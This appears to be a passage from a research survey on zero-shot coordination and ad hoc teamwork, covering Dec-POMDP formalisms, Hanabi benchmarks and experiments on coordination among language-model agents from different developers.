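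The lamp has two equally good codes, so separately trained agents should show the animal, which earns 7. But if Bob always guesses and is right with probability $p$, showing it is worth $10(2p-1)-3$, which exceeds the 1 Alice gets for ending the game only when $p$ is above 0.7. If showing the animal reduces the reward by 8, Bob has to be right more than 95% of the time. A bonus large enough to prevent private codes also makes Bob guess wrong too often, so Alice learns to end the game, though showing the animal to a reliable Bob would earn 2.

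Researchers usually test zero-shot coordination with copies of the same program that differ only in their random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this makes the problem too easy in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained Other-Play agents with 11 versions of the code for another card game, Yokai. Separately trained agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This supports the usual test, although the same researchers made all the versions and discarded 11 others whose agents played poorly even with their training partners.

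In *ad hoc teamwork*, by contrast, partners may have learned by any method, or may be human. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human-like Hanabi partners from more than 100,000 games between people. They released only a small part of this data for others to train on. The table shows two-player scores with these partners.

| Agent | Average score |
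|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 |
| Best reply to an imitation of the released games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play with independent PPO | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, told the human conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |
| Imitation of the released games | 2.12 |

The human-like partners scored 22.76 with each other, so off-belief learning comes close to that score without human data. Forkel and colleagues' agents were not in this comparison, and their high scores with one another do not show that they would play well with people. *JaxAHT* (2026) points out that researchers in ad hoc teamwork usually design their own test partners, which makes results from different papers hard to compare, so it offers a shared set.

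A Dec-POMDP cannot express zero-shot coordination because its objective is the value of a joint policy, and choosing the 0.9 lever is a mistake by that measure. Other-Play needs a different objective because an agent doesn't know which of several optimal policies its partner has learned.

A planner can handle a partner drawn from a known list by putting the partner's type and memory into the hidden state and solving a POMDP for the newcomer. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits Albrecht and Ramamoorthy with the first comprehensive model for unknown teammates, the stochastic Bayesian game of 2013. A 2021 extension lets agents join and leave. A Dec-POMDP can also represent a changing team by recording in the state who is present, but with 20 possible members this alone multiplies the number of states by about a million.

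### Teams of language models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 model teams of language models as Dec-POMDPs. An updated version of *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a formulation in which an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is its whole response, and the horizon is the maximum number of turns. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) add a vocabulary of tokens, a maximum response length, and a context window that limits how much history an agent can use.

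All these sets are finite, so the model can express such a team, but it would be too large to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, an agent has about $10^{470}$ actions. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities, so exact planners cannot be used, and researchers train the language models by reinforcement learning instead. Chen, Liu and Amato also train a small network to summarise the information each agent has. During training, the network learns to predict the hidden state and the partner's next action. This improved results in Minecraft, web search and tool use. They prove that the summary loses nothing if it contains everything relevant to future reward, but do not show that a learned summary meets this condition.

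The formalism also predicts that if agents can share information without penalty, a team should do as well as a single agent with all the information. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on legal, financial, medical and software problems. They identified the facts needed for each decision, then either gave them all to one model or divided them among several. Dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. When the models also had to find their facts in longer documents, the rate fell by another 19.9 points.

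Part of this loss fits the theory, because the messages were limited in length. In tests on legal problems, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain, so the remaining failures probably had other causes. One was that coordinators asked narrow questions without knowing what their partners knew. In financial problems, coordinated teams had a significant disadvantage when one participant held most of the facts, and this disappeared when coordinators simply invited their partners to contribute instead.

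A language model's policy can also get worse as its prompt grows, even though more information cannot hurt an optimal policy. In a set of tax problems, some participants had documents but none of the needed facts. Deleting their messages, which an optimal decision maker would have ignored, raised the success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%.

The same gap explains a dispute about whether such teams are worth building. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues that one model with the full context $C$ should do at least as well as a team that passes on messages $M$ derived from it. The messages cannot contain more information about the correct answer $Y$ than the context does:

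$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

The inequality is correct, but it describes what an ideal reader could do. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that such theorems assume a single agent whose accuracy does not depend on the length of its context. It cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by dividing the task into single steps. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) finds that teams gain when the benefit of shorter contexts outweighs the loss of information in messages. The gains shrink or reverse for stronger models, which can already find the relevant information in a long context.

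Training can bring teams closer to what the theory recommends. Park and colleagues trained a team on contracts, rewarding only its final decisions, and the share of problems in which its coordinator questioned every participant rose from 80.6% to 100%. The average score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. On merger agreements, which were not in the training data, the coordinator still questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

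Language models also have to coordinate with partners from other developers. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing Bob the animal reduces the reward by 5, leaving a safe total of 5. If Alice uses the lamp and Bob's code is equally likely to match hers or be the reverse, the average reward is 0. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless treated a lit lamp as naturally meaning "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning "dog". The models made similar mistakes in a small version of Hanabi.

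The Dec-POMDP formalism with Other-Play's objective predicts that the lamp is a poor choice for strangers. But it cannot represent the effect of wording, because relabelling actions leaves the problem unchanged. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", GPT models showed the animal more often and some other models less often. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced the share of games in which it showed the animal from about 75% to 5%, though the copies did not share a code.

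The wording of labels can also help agents coordinate. In another game, nearly all the models that wrote their policies as programs paired A with 1 and C with 2, and so earned more than they would have from the safe option, which methods without access to labels choose. Alphabetical order is a fragile basis for a convention, though, because translation can change it. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

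Results from other tests are mixed. In *Sanzaru* (2026), models often failed to settle on a shared code for solving puzzles, and sent messages that their partners could not receive, even after being told of their partners' limitations. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence, from a test that combined only two models, that a mixed team's score in Hanabi falls between the scores each model gets when teamed with itself, without the collapse seen in reinforcement-learning agents. More capable models are not reliably better at this. Hayler and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-14B played the cat-and-dog game correctly while a much larger model from the same family did not, and that GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

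Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a short set of written principles that all developers add to their prompts, such as avoiding any signal whose meaning could equally be reversed. With these principles, models in the cat-and-dog game consistently showed the animal. Failures became less common in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principles also made the models too cautious. The models kept choosing the safe option in games where partners could have built up a convention over several rounds.
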